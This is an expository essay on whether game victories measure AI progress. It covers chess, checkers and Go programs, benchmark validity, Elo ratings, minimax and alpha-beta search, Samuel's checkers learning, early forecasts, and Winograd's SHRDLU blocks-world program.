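# Games as a measure of AI progress: chess, checkers, Go and the case for testing AI on paid work

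## What a game result is supposed to show

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence (AI) since they took up the subject around 1950. Programmers wrote software that played checkers, chess and Go, matched it against strong human players, and reported each win as a milestone. People have long disputed what these wins showed about machines in general. The usual example is Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could only play chess and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match.

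Later programs learned their games from experience but were hardly broader than earlier ones. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from the laboratory DeepMind, used one learning method to surpass the best humans at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). But *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the method produced a separate single-game player for each. The neural network, the part of the program that training shapes, cannot play chess if it was trained for Go.

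Critics conclude that a win at chess shows only skill at chess. Richard Socher, formerly chief AI scientist at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that when AI solved chess, it did not become smarter than people but "just got good at chess". In his view, people read too much into the result because they assume that whatever is hard for humans must also be hard for computers.

Defenders of games as tests care more about the method a program uses than about the game it plays. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis argues that the 2016 victory of its program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sae Dol showed that the laboratory had techniques ready for real scientific problems. That claim can be true even if playing Go well takes no general intelligence. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), a paper in favour of games as tests, concedes that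 playing chess well does not require general intelligence, since relatively simple programs now beat every human at it.

### Why researchers test on games

Chess has exact rules and a clear winner. A computer can replay it millions of times at almost no cost, and researchers can compare the results with human experts. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists many such advantages. The rules of Go fit in a few lines, yet the game has enormous depth. Many games keep a running score, so researchers can detect small improvements even among poor players. Games can also run quickly, and one competition used a version of Super Mario Bros that ran a couple of hundred games per second. In the paper's comparison, work with physical robots does badly on simplicity, cost and speed.

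Games are attractive partly because the stakes are low. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that they let people practise something important many times in an environment that is "serious, but not serious, in a sense".

Most paid work lacks these conveniences. Take a freelance designer whom a small firm hires to redo its website:

- The goal is vague. The owner wants the site to look more modern and cannot say what that means.
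- Information is missing. Both chess players see the whole board, but the designer does not know which pages bring in orders, or what the owner's business partner will object to.
- Conditions change midway, when the firm drops a product or halves the budget.
- The owner has to accept the result, and may refuse it for reasons that nobody wrote down.
- Errors cost something. If the order form fails, the firm loses sales.

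For a program that learns, the vague goals of real-world tasks are perhaps their deepest difference from games, because the program needs a score to maximize. Quanta Magazine (2018) contrasts AlphaZero, which counted a win as plus one, a draw as zero and a loss as minus one, with a self-driving car. The car has to arrive promptly, obey the law and give human life its proper weight in uncertain situations, and nobody has a simple score for that.

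Changing conditions include any shift in requirements, roles, resources or conditions that the worker did not cause, according to *Harder Than the Task* (2026), which classifies the kinds of difficulty that AI tests capture. A chess opponent changes the position with every move, but the rules and the object of the game stay the same. How much errors matter depends on the consequences of playing, which are "optional and negotiable" in a definition of games that Schaul and colleagues quote from the game scholar Juul.

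*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, gives a rough estimate of how much these differences affect AI performance on software and research tasks. METR checked each task for 16 "messy" features of real work, such as real-time coordination or a limited resource. Each additional feature was associated with a drop of roughly 8.1% in the average success rate. But success rose over time at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, which suggests that a tidy test can track the direction of progress while overstating how well AI performs on messier work. The study doesn't cover very messy tasks, since the average task had only 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight.

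Some games are less tidy than chess. Poker players, for example, can't see their opponents' cards. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *From Atari to EVE Online*, acknowledge that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books". They describe a move to EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of people share one economy and form alliances that last for years. The research begins on an offline copy without live players, so mistakes there still don't harm any customers.

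### Benchmarks, construct validity and the Elo rating

A benchmark is a fixed task with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems or track progress. Its construct validity is how well it measures the ability people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. In a chess match, the task is to play and the metric is the result. If the phenomenon is strength at chess, construct validity is about as high as it can be, because the test consists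 of what it measures, but treating the result as a measure of intelligence requires an argument that connects chess to intelligence.

Other benchmarks need that argument too. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions or write code. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

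*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) also compared how models ranked across 56 benchmarks. If one group of tests measures reasoning and another measures knowledge, the rankings should agree more closely within a group than between groups. They agreed about equally well in both cases, so the tests may not measure separate abilities. Another possible explanation is that models good at one of these things tend to be good at the others. That would distinguish them from Deep Blue, which was skilled only at chess.

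In chess itself the standard measure is the Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a number for playing strength, which officials compute from results against other rated players and which predicts the score between any two of them. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

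For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games, for example with 76 wins and 24 losses or with 52 wins and 48 draws. (The international chess federation, FIDE, uses printed tables, which the formula closely approximates, according to its *Some comments on the Rating system*.) After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. If one game can shift a rating by at most ten points, the 200-point favourite gains 2.4 points by winning and loses 7.6 by losing.

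The formula uses only the difference between players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction. The regulations of FIDE (2023) call the scale "an arbitrary one". A rating therefore describes strength at one game, among the players who compete with one another. A chess program that rises from 2,800 to 3,600 should score about 99% against its former self. That is an enormous improvement at chess, but the rating doesn't predict how well the program would play Go or do bookkeeping.

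### Four claims that a win may support

Reports of a victory tend to run several conclusions together. They are easier to judge apart:

1. The program is strong at this game.
2. Its method works on other problems.
3. Machines are nearer to general ability.
4. The economy will soon change.

A match mostly settles whether the program is strong, but the conditions matter. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, beat a professional team twice and won 99.4% of its games against the public. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

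Whether the method works elsewhere is a question of transfer, which means using something gained on one task (a program, a method, a skill) to do better on a different task. Schaul and colleagues, who favour games as tests, recall the old argument that progress on chess would yield techniques useful for real-world problems, and they answer "well, no". In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) extended the complaint to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, for which he knew of no application outside board games. That remark is now out of date, because Hassabis can point to AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements with AlphaZero's learning and search methods. A method can evidently transfer even if the trained program cannot, but only the later work in mathematics established this, and nobody could have inferred it from the score in Seoul.

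Chollet objects that skill at a game need not show general ability. With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice games, a program can reach almost any level at a task its developers knew about in advance, and still be unable to learn a new one. He therefore proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Some defenders of games have reached a similar position. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single famous game with a sample of all the games that people make for one another, and giving the machine and the human player the same limited time to learn each one. It argues that human games, taken together, cover nearly every human skill. The remaining disagreement is over whether a large enough sample of games can represent the rest of life, which is again a question of construct validity.

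A win at a game is weakest as evidence for the economic claim, which is also the most demanding. For AI to change the economy, a system has to do something that people pay for, at a price and an error rate they will accept, and firms have to reorganise around it. A board game provides no information about any of these conditions. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built tests from paid work to observe at least the first one directly.

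### When a win is weak evidence

The same victory can be strong evidence that an AI system can do a particular job, or almost no evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 systems (10%) can do the job, and that each of those 100 has a 90% chance of winning a certain game. Then about 90 of them will win.

Now suppose that systems that cannot do the job win only 10% of the time. That adds 90 winners from the other 900 systems, so half of the 180 winners can do the job. A win therefore raises the chance that a system can do the job from 10% to 50%. But if systems that cannot do the job win 80% of the time, they add 720 winners. Only 90 of the 810 winners can then do the job, so a win raises the chance from 10% to about 11%.

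The two cases differ only in how often a system wins without the ability in question, and people misjudge this rate when they reason from human players. Nobody is born knowing chess, as Chollet observes, so a person who plays it well must have used a general capacity to learn, and would probably do well at other things. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, noted in 1973 that chess draws on planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. That is true of people, but a machine can reach the same moves by a shortcut that uses none of them.

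How difficult a game seems is a poor guide to whether a shortcut exists. The researcher Noam Brown gave VentureBeat the example of Counter-Strike, a team shooting game that seems to demand cooperation and long-term planning. Programs have been able to beat human players at it since the 1990s, because fast reflexes and accurate aim are enough to do quite well.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) takes this line of thought to its limit and holds that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring general intelligence from correct answers, since an answer does not reveal what produced it. That goes too far, because in the first of the two cases a win multiplied the chance by five without anyone looking inside the system. The argument does show that a tester needs some reason to think shortcuts are rare, such as the game being new to the system and its developers.

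The arithmetic also applies to defeats. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper in which Julian Togelius and colleagues reason that an AI unable to handle an unfamiliar video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. This follows only if systems that can do useful work usually win such games. But according to the same article, language models excel at programming, which is paid work, and play unfamiliar games surprisingly badly. If capable systems win 20% of the time and the others 10%, a defeat lowers the chance that a system can do the job from 10% to 9%.

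## Why early researchers chose chess and checkers (1950–1970)

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was the first published article on the subject. Shannon called the problem "perhaps of no practical importance" but hoped that solving it would help researchers solve more significant ones. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including machines to design electrical filters, route telephone calls, translate languages and make decisions in simplified military operations.

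Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules define the allowed moves and the goal exactly. The problem is neither trivial nor too hard to solve satisfactorily. The game's discrete pieces and squares suit a digital computer. Finally, people generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow what they mean by "thinking".

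Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The British mathematician Alan Turing used a chess-playing computer as an example of a thinking machine in 1946. He later wrote a chess program on paper because no existing machine could run it. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the historian Nathan Ensmenger dates this program to 1953, the year Turing's chapter on computers and games appeared.

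### Minimax and the size of the game tree

In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. These lines branch out from the current position and form the game tree. Shannon estimated its size by assuming about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves (one by White, one by Black) and a game of 40 such pairs. That makes 10^120 lines of play. At one line per microsecond, the first move would take about 3 × 10^106 years. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is true but far too low.)

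Ensmenger assumes 38 legal moves per position and a game of 84 half-moves, 42 by each side. He gives the number of possible move sequences as roughly 10^134, but 38^84 is about 5 × 10^132. Either way, there are far too many sequences for a computer to calculate them all.

A practical program has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. For this it uses an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a number saying how good it is for one side. Shannon's example comes to this, with one letter for each difference between the two sides:

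f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3m + p − 0.5w + 0.1v

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's. The letters k, q, r and p are for kings, queens, rooks and pawns, m is for bishops and knights together, w is for three kinds of badly placed pawn, and v is for legal moves. If White has one extra pawn, one more badly placed pawn than Black and eight more legal moves, the score is 1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = +1.3. Shannon took the piece values from ordinary chess teaching, and the 0.5 and 0.1 were his own rough guesses.

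The program also has to allow for the opponent's replies. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, the leaves of this small tree. Shannon drew a tree of this shape, in which Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6. The other six scores here are invented.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
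|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +8, +2 | −7 |
| C | −6, +3, +9 | −6 |

Move C could lead to +9, but Black chooses the reply and would pick the one worth −6. The program therefore finds the lowest score in each row and plays the move whose lowest score is highest, which is A. This rule is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the leaves, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

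### Alpha-beta pruning

The program can reach the same decision from five of the nine leaves. It first examines all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees +1. It then examines the first reply to B, which is worth −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less after B, so B is worse than A and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C rules out C in the same way.

This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. In deeper trees, the program tracks the score each side can already secure elsewhere and stops searching a branch once it finds that one side would never let the game go there. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who wrote the best-known early checkers program, explains the method in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) and credits its name to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. Samuel stresses that pruning always leads to the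 move that a full search to the same depth would have chosen.

How much work it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it took C first, then B, then A, and read each row of the table from right to left, it would have to examine all nine leaves. With perfect ordering, b moves per position and an even depth of d half-moves, the number of leaves falls from b^d to

2 × b^(d/2) − 1

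For the small tree, this gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 leaves. With 38 moves per position and a depth of four, a full search reaches 38^4 = 2,085,136 leaves, while alpha-beta with perfect move ordering reaches 2 × 38^2 − 1 = 2,887, about 1/722 as many.

Samuel's program came fairly close to ordering its moves perfectly, which no program can do because it would have to know the best moves before searching for them. He reports that checkers offers an average of about six moves per position, allowing for forced captures. Alpha-beta alone cut the effective number to about four, and his best ordering methods cut it to 2.6. Perfect ordering would cut it to the square root of six, about 2.4.

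The number of leaves still grows exponentially with depth. Even with perfect ordering, a search of Ensmenger's full chess tree would have to examine 2 × 38^42 leaves, or about 4.5 × 10^66, so programmers still had to decide where to stop searching.

### Type A and Type B programs

Shannon described two ways for a program to choose a move. A Type A program searches every move to a fixed depth, and he expected it to be slow and weak. Without alpha-beta pruning, which his estimate did not include, looking three moves ahead for each side would require about a billion evaluations. That would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a million evaluations a second. A fixed depth also causes blunders. If the search stops just after White has captured Black's queen, the evaluation function gives White a huge lead, although Black is about to take White's queen in return.

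A Type B program searches only promising moves and follows them until the position is quiet enough to evaluate. Shannon proposed giving priority to checks, captures and attacks. He drew partly on experiments in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud. In one experiment, a master considered just 16 lines of play and 44 positions before choosing a move.

Ensmenger presents Type B as Shannon's attempt to imitate human thought, but Shannon's own view was more mixed. He wrote that programmers should not design the strategy "in our own image" but should fit it to the computer, which is fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition. It should therefore calculate more than people do, with some selection to limit the amount of calculation. Shannon was already separating good chess from humanlike thinking, which weakens the inference that a program that plays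 well thinks like a person.

### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested that a second program could adjust the weights in the evaluation function based on the results of games. Samuel built a checkers program that did something similar. He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate more on learning.

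In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel wrote that an activity suitable for machine-learning experiments must have definite, known rules, and acknowledged that "many problems of economic importance do not". A program might in principle learn the rules too, but he left that complication for later.

Samuel's checkers program looked ahead with minimax and scored positions with a weighted sum, as Shannon had proposed. The most important term was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. In later experiments, the program also used 16 other terms at a time, which it picked from a list of 38 that Samuel had written. The list included freedom of movement and control of the centre.

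Samuel's checkers program learned partly by saving positions from its games, together with the scores its searches had produced. If a search three half-moves deep ended at a saved position whose score came from an earlier search of the same depth, the program in effect looked six half-moves ahead while searching only three. The tape eventually held about 53,000 positions, and the program discarded those it rarely used.

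The other method changed the weights. After a move, the program compared its earlier estimate of the position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the earlier estimate had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had favoured it and less to those that had counted against it. In effect, the program trained its quick estimate to predict the result of a longer search.

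Samuel's checkers program practiced by playing against itself. One copy, which Samuel called Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while a second copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights, in case small adjustments could no longer improve them. DeepMind's Go programs later used self-play on a much larger scale.

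After 28 such games, people who played the program described it as better than average. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. Learning by memory gave the program good openings and endings but did little for its middle game. The version that adjusted its weights played the middle game well, but after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner.

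People also supplied more of the knowledge than the word "learning" suggests. Samuel fixed the rule that having more pieces is good. If he had reversed it, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away. He wrote the list of terms too, and in 1967 he acknowledged that he had made no progress towards a program that could invent its own terms.

Samuel concluded in 1959 that such learning methods might eventually become economical for real-life problems. His work first benefited computer design, when IBM added instructions for logical operations to its early computers at his urging and other designers quickly adopted them.

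### The 1962 game against Robert Nealey

In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind checkers player from Connecticut. The editors of an anthology on AI had asked Samuel for an account of the program's best game, and he looked for a strong opponent. IBM's *Research News* billed Nealey as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players".

The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer later checked these claims in a passage reprinted on the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He found that Nealey was not yet state champion, a title he won in 1966, and had not played in any of the leading tournaments. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls Nealey a "self-described" master.

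The moves don't support the publicity either. Schaeffer analysed the game with Chinook, a much stronger program that he and his colleagues built decades later. The position was level until Nealey's 16th move, which gave Samuel's program a king for nothing. Samuel's program then made a serious mistake on move 25, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. Nealey still wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep".

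Nealey won the rematch, played by post over more than five months, with one win and five draws. The program did worse against the best players. In his 1967 paper, Samuel says that the world champion, Walter Hellman, beat it in all four games they played by mail in 1965 and drew one hurried game in person. Schaeffer writes that it lost all eight games against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, in 1966. The two accounts may describe different occasions, but neither suggests that the program played at championship strength.

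Samuel had hoped that the new way of combining the terms he introduced in 1967 would close the gap. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that these hopes "were never realized". Even players below master level had found the program's weaknesses and steered games towards them.

People later exaggerated the program's single win over Nealey. In 1979 a writer in *Omni* magazine stated that "Computers became unbeatable in checkers several years ago." The win was weak evidence even that the program was strong at checkers, because it was one game against an overrated opponent who blundered.

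### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast

Simon made the best-known prediction about computer chess on 14 November 1957, in a banquet lecture to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the lecture with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. They also predicted that in the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about them.

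Their main subject was management. According to the passages reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they called a problem well-structured if people can state it in numbers and solve it with known, feasible methods. Most important executive decisions don't meet this definition. A manager drafting a sick-leave policy has to find words rather than numbers, nobody can quantify the goal of a public relations department, and most practical problems have no feasible algorithm. People instead rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but don't guarantee a solution.

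Simon and Newell argued that computers could now use heuristics too. They pointed to a program they had written with J. C. Shaw to discover proofs, a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and another that played a fair game of checkers. They admitted that such examples were still very few, but they expected machines to handle, within a "visible future", the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

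Chess was a poor test of this argument. It resembles management in having no feasible algorithm for perfect play. But its goal is exact, and Shannon had already shown how to write the arrangement of the pieces as 64 whole numbers. A program could therefore beat the champion without dealing with vague goals or words, as Deep Blue did in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked Simon and Newell's forecasts in a *Letter to the Editor* in 1958, proposing a "Principle of Optimism" under which forecasters would never make negative predictions. Simon and Newell wrote a reply (1958) to what they took to be charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. In 1965 Bellman himself thought it safe to predict that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years, but his prediction also failed to come true in time.

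Simon never withdrew the forecasts. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That description is hard to accept for the dates he predicted, but easier to defend if the forecasts were meant to identify what computers would eventually do.

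### How chess became the "fruit fly" of AI

AI researchers have long said that chess has the same role in their field as the fruit fly, *Drosophila*, has in genetics. Geneticists study the fly because it is cheap to keep and breeds quickly, and because much of what they learn from it applies to other animals. The comparison goes back to Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician who ran chess programs at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow.

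There is little evidence for who first called chess the *Drosophila* of AI. McCarthy (1990), in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, credits Kronrod "to the best of my recollection". He says that Kronrod may have used the phrase to answer physicists who complained about the computer time he was using for chess, probably in 1966, during a match by telegraph against Stanford University. Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965 and says that Simon was the first to use the analogy in print, in 1973.

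Ensmenger argues that the structure of chess cannot explain why researchers preferred it, because checkers, Go and the matchstick game Nim also have exact rules. He points instead to its prestige as a sign of intellect and to the many early programmers who played it. Chess also had a standard notation, which gave researchers a large store of recorded games, openings and puzzles that they could easily feed to a computer. Its ratings and tournaments let them show steady progress at a time when other branches of AI had little to show.

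Chess matches were also good publicity. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had mocked the chess programs of the mid-1960s, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for him to play MacHack, an MIT program that beat him soundly, and publicized the result to deflect his criticism of AI. Ensmenger notes that Dreyfus had never claimed to be a skilled player and that his defeat had no bearing on his argument.

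In Ensmenger's account, this culture of competition favoured deep search. Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and programmers could improve one part, such as the evaluation function, without rewriting the rest. A faster computer also made the program stronger without any new ideas. Type B programs, which he considers closer to human play and more useful for other kinds of planning, seldom won tournaments.

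Ensmenger's account needs two corrections. He often contrasts minimax with Type B, but Shannon's Type B programs also used minimax. The choice was between searching all moves and searching a selection. He also says that performance rose linearly with computing speed. Faster hardware helped reliably, and the number of positions examined rose in proportion to speed. But with 38 moves per position, searching every move one half-move deeper takes 38 times the work, or about six times with perfectly ordered alpha-beta.

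### Whether chess crowded out other research

Ensmenger argues more broadly that chess, and deep search in particular, overshadowed other problems and techniques in AI. He has good evidence that research narrowed within computer chess. Programmers almost completely abandoned Type B after Chess 4.0, which relied on minimax and alpha-beta, succeeded in the American computer championships of the early 1970s. Elsewhere he dates this change to the end of the 1960s, but the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* supports the later date, describing Type B as the most popular approach until the 1970s.

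For AI as a whole, he relies mainly on the regrets of people who worked in or near the field. Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy thought it "unfortunate that computer chess was given such a powerful idea so early", and McCarthy later compared the result to breeding fruit flies for racing. They were well informed, but they complained mostly that computer chess taught researchers too little, which can be true even if it took nothing away from work on language, vision or robots.

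To show that chess crowded out other AI research, a historian would need to compare the number of papers, the money and the staff in each branch of the field. Ensmenger mentions hundreds of papers on computer chess but makes no such comparison. His account also allows another explanation. Researchers on language and automated reasoning had no successes to match those in chess, perhaps because their problems were harder. And hobbyists with home computers, who might not otherwise have done AI research, wrote many of the later chess programs.

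The methods were also less isolated than his account implies. Samuel observed that alpha-beta is a special case of "branch and bound", a technique that discards any group of solutions that cannot beat the best one found so far. Operations researchers were using it on practical planning problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. But Samuel added that people had rediscovered the idea many times, so its usefulness in planning does not show that it came from games.

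The clearest case of lost funding in this history concerns checkers. According to the University of Alberta, researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years after 1962 because they wrongly thought Samuel had solved it. In the early 1990s, Canada's main science funding agency rejected Schaeffer's application for money to study AI through checkers. In 1992 he asked an agency member why, and the answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" This is only one applicant's account, but it identifies both the rejected project and the mistaken belief behind the rejection, and Ensmenger's evidence does not do that for any field outside games.

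## SHRDLU and the blocks world (1968–1979)

While programmers were entering chess programs in tournaments, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were turning from games to micro-worlds, small artificial domains whose objects and rules a programmer can specify completely. The best known is the blocks world, a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. Between 1968 and 1970, a doctoral student, Terry Winograd, wrote SHRDLU, a program that carried out typed English commands in a simulated blocks world and answered questions about what it had done.

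Conversation is closer to useful work than chess is, and SHRDLU revived hopes for machines with general abilities. But SHRDLU's simulated table of blocks was as closed a world as a chessboard, and critics in the 1970s treated the two alike.

### Why MIT researchers simplified the world

In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, named the blocks world and children's stories as their main subjects. They considered these "better suited" to research on vision, language and common sense than the puzzles, games and theorem-proving of AI's early years. Unlike a chess program, a robot that stacks blocks needs an account of what it means for one thing to rest on another.

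Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert simplified the world for the same reason that a physicist starts with a ball rolling without friction. In a draft funding proposal of 1970, they admitted that a micro-world was a "fairyland" and that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. They hoped to build a collection of these models and learn to use the models' predictions anyway.

Minsky and Papert had some evidence that crude theories could achieve a lot. In 1964 T. G. Evans wrote a program for the picture puzzles in intelligence tests, which ask the reader to complete "A is to B as C is to…". The program described A and C in terms such as "inside" and "left of". It worked out how the description of A must change to fit B, made the same change to the description of C, and picked the answer that fit best. It did about as well as fifteen-year-olds, although many people had expected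 such a simple scheme to fail. Minsky and Papert conceded that it handled only one kind of problem and did not improve with experience.

They also expected simple theories to work better in combination. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, addressed to the US Defense Department's research agency, gives an example from vision. One method located objects by focusing a camera, and another by working out which objects must be supporting which. The focus method was less accurate but free of the gross errors that sometimes occurred with the other, and together the two were reliable and precise.

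### How SHRDLU worked

Winograd could have chosen a topic with more commercial value. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), he said that Bill Woods at Harvard was studying language using airline reservations, which Winograd did not find very interesting. Minsky suggested children's stories, but Winograd doubted that they were as simple as Minsky thought. Others in the laboratory were building robots that moved real blocks, so Winograd settled on conversation about blocks, though he never connected his program to a robot arm.

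*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) explains that SHRDLU's table existed only as a picture on a screen and a list of statements in the computer's memory. The statement (COLOR-OF B1 RED) means that object B1 is red, and (SUPPORT B1 B2) means that B2 rests on B1. Other statements give each object's type, shape and position.

SHRDLU's parser worked out the grammar of each sentence. It looked for groups of words that carry a unit of meaning, such as "the blue pyramid". Other parts of the program tested each group as soon as the parser found it. Some tests used simple labels. For example, the dictionary labelled tables as inanimate and required an animate subject for "pick up", so SHRDLU could answer "no" when Winograd asked whether the table could pick up blocks.

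SHRDLU represented the meaning of a phrase as a procedure, a short program that the computer could run. "A red cube which supports a pyramid" became roughly this:

1. Find a block.
2. Check that it is red.
3. Check that its sides are equal.
4. Find a pyramid.
5. Check that the block supports the pyramid.

If a check failed, SHRDLU went back to its most recent choice and tried another object. The same procedure could find a cube for the hand to move, answer a question about the cube, or test whether a particular object fitted the description.

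SHRDLU turned commands into goals, which its planning system broke into smaller goals. For example, to grasp block B1 while the hand was holding B2, the program first had to get rid of B2 by putting it on the table, which required finding an empty place there and moving the hand to it. To clear the top of a block, the program checked for an object resting on it, removed that object and repeated this until nothing was left.

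SHRDLU also kept a record of its actions and the goals behind them, which it used to answer questions about why it had done something. When Winograd asked why it had picked up the green pyramid, the program gave its goal as getting rid of the pyramid. He kept asking why, and each answer gave the next higher goal: to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to build a stack, and finally "because you asked me to". When asked how it had done something, the program listed the smaller goals.

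### How SHRDLU resolved an ambiguous command

One command in the published dialogue was "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". This could mean either to put the pyramid that was on a block into the box, or to put the pyramid on top of a block that was already in the box. SHRDLU had earlier listed the contents of the box as the blue pyramid and a blue block.

Ben-Avi, in *Shrdlu*, a set of course notes, goes through the analysis in more detail than Winograd's paper. Together they give these steps:

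1. The sentence begins with "put", which the dictionary lists as a verb. A verb in that position usually signals a command, so the parser looks for a group of words that names the thing to move.
2. It first tries "the blue pyramid on the block", because "on the block" can describe a pyramid.
3. The word "the" implies a particular object, so the program searches its statements for a blue pyramid that is on a block. It finds none, because the blue pyramid is standing on the floor of the box.
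4. The parser goes back and shortens the group to "the blue pyramid", which matches one object.
5. It then tries "on the block in the box" as the destination. The program searches for a block in the box and finds the blue one.
6. The command is now a goal, to have that pyramid on that block. The planning system makes sure that both are clear, the simulated hand moves the pyramid, and the program prints "OK".

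Grammar alone could not have determined which reading was correct. If the blue pyramid had been standing on a block elsewhere, the first reading would have passed the test and SHRDLU would have put the pyramid into the box. Ben-Avi notes that earlier parsers could at best return every possible reading.

The dialogue is limited as evidence because Winograd chose its 44 inputs. He wrote that his grammar had no patterns added specially for the dialogue, but the demonstration doesn't show how often the program would fail on other people's sentences. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) discussed ELIZA, an earlier program that imitated a psychiatrist by rearranging the user's words. He warned that people read their own understanding into a program's replies, so a good reply may come from a trick. His own program did much more than ELIZA, and he published enough about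 how it worked for readers to check.

### Why the program did not extend

SHRDLU started with complete information about the colour, shape, size and position of every object on its table. Winograd left one property, ownership, for the user to fill in. The program could also learn new words, but only by combining old ones. When Winograd told it that a "steeple" is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, it was able to build one because its dictionary already covered stacks, cubes, pyramids and green.

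Outside such a table, a program meets things nobody has listed. As Ben-Avi points out, "every block" meant every block in SHRDLU's records. After Winograd said he owned all the blocks that were not red, the program could work out who owned any block on the table. It could not conclude anything about a block in the next room, or ask what colour it was. It also could not consider what would have happened if the big red block had been in the box.

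Winograd illustrates the missing knowledge with the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." If the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, "it" is the table, because people don't mend bottles with tools. If the speaker has just asked for furniture polish, "it" is the bottle, because people might polish a table after a spill but wouldn't polish a broken one. To choose correctly, a program needs information about tools, polish, glass and liquids, and about why people mention one thing after another.

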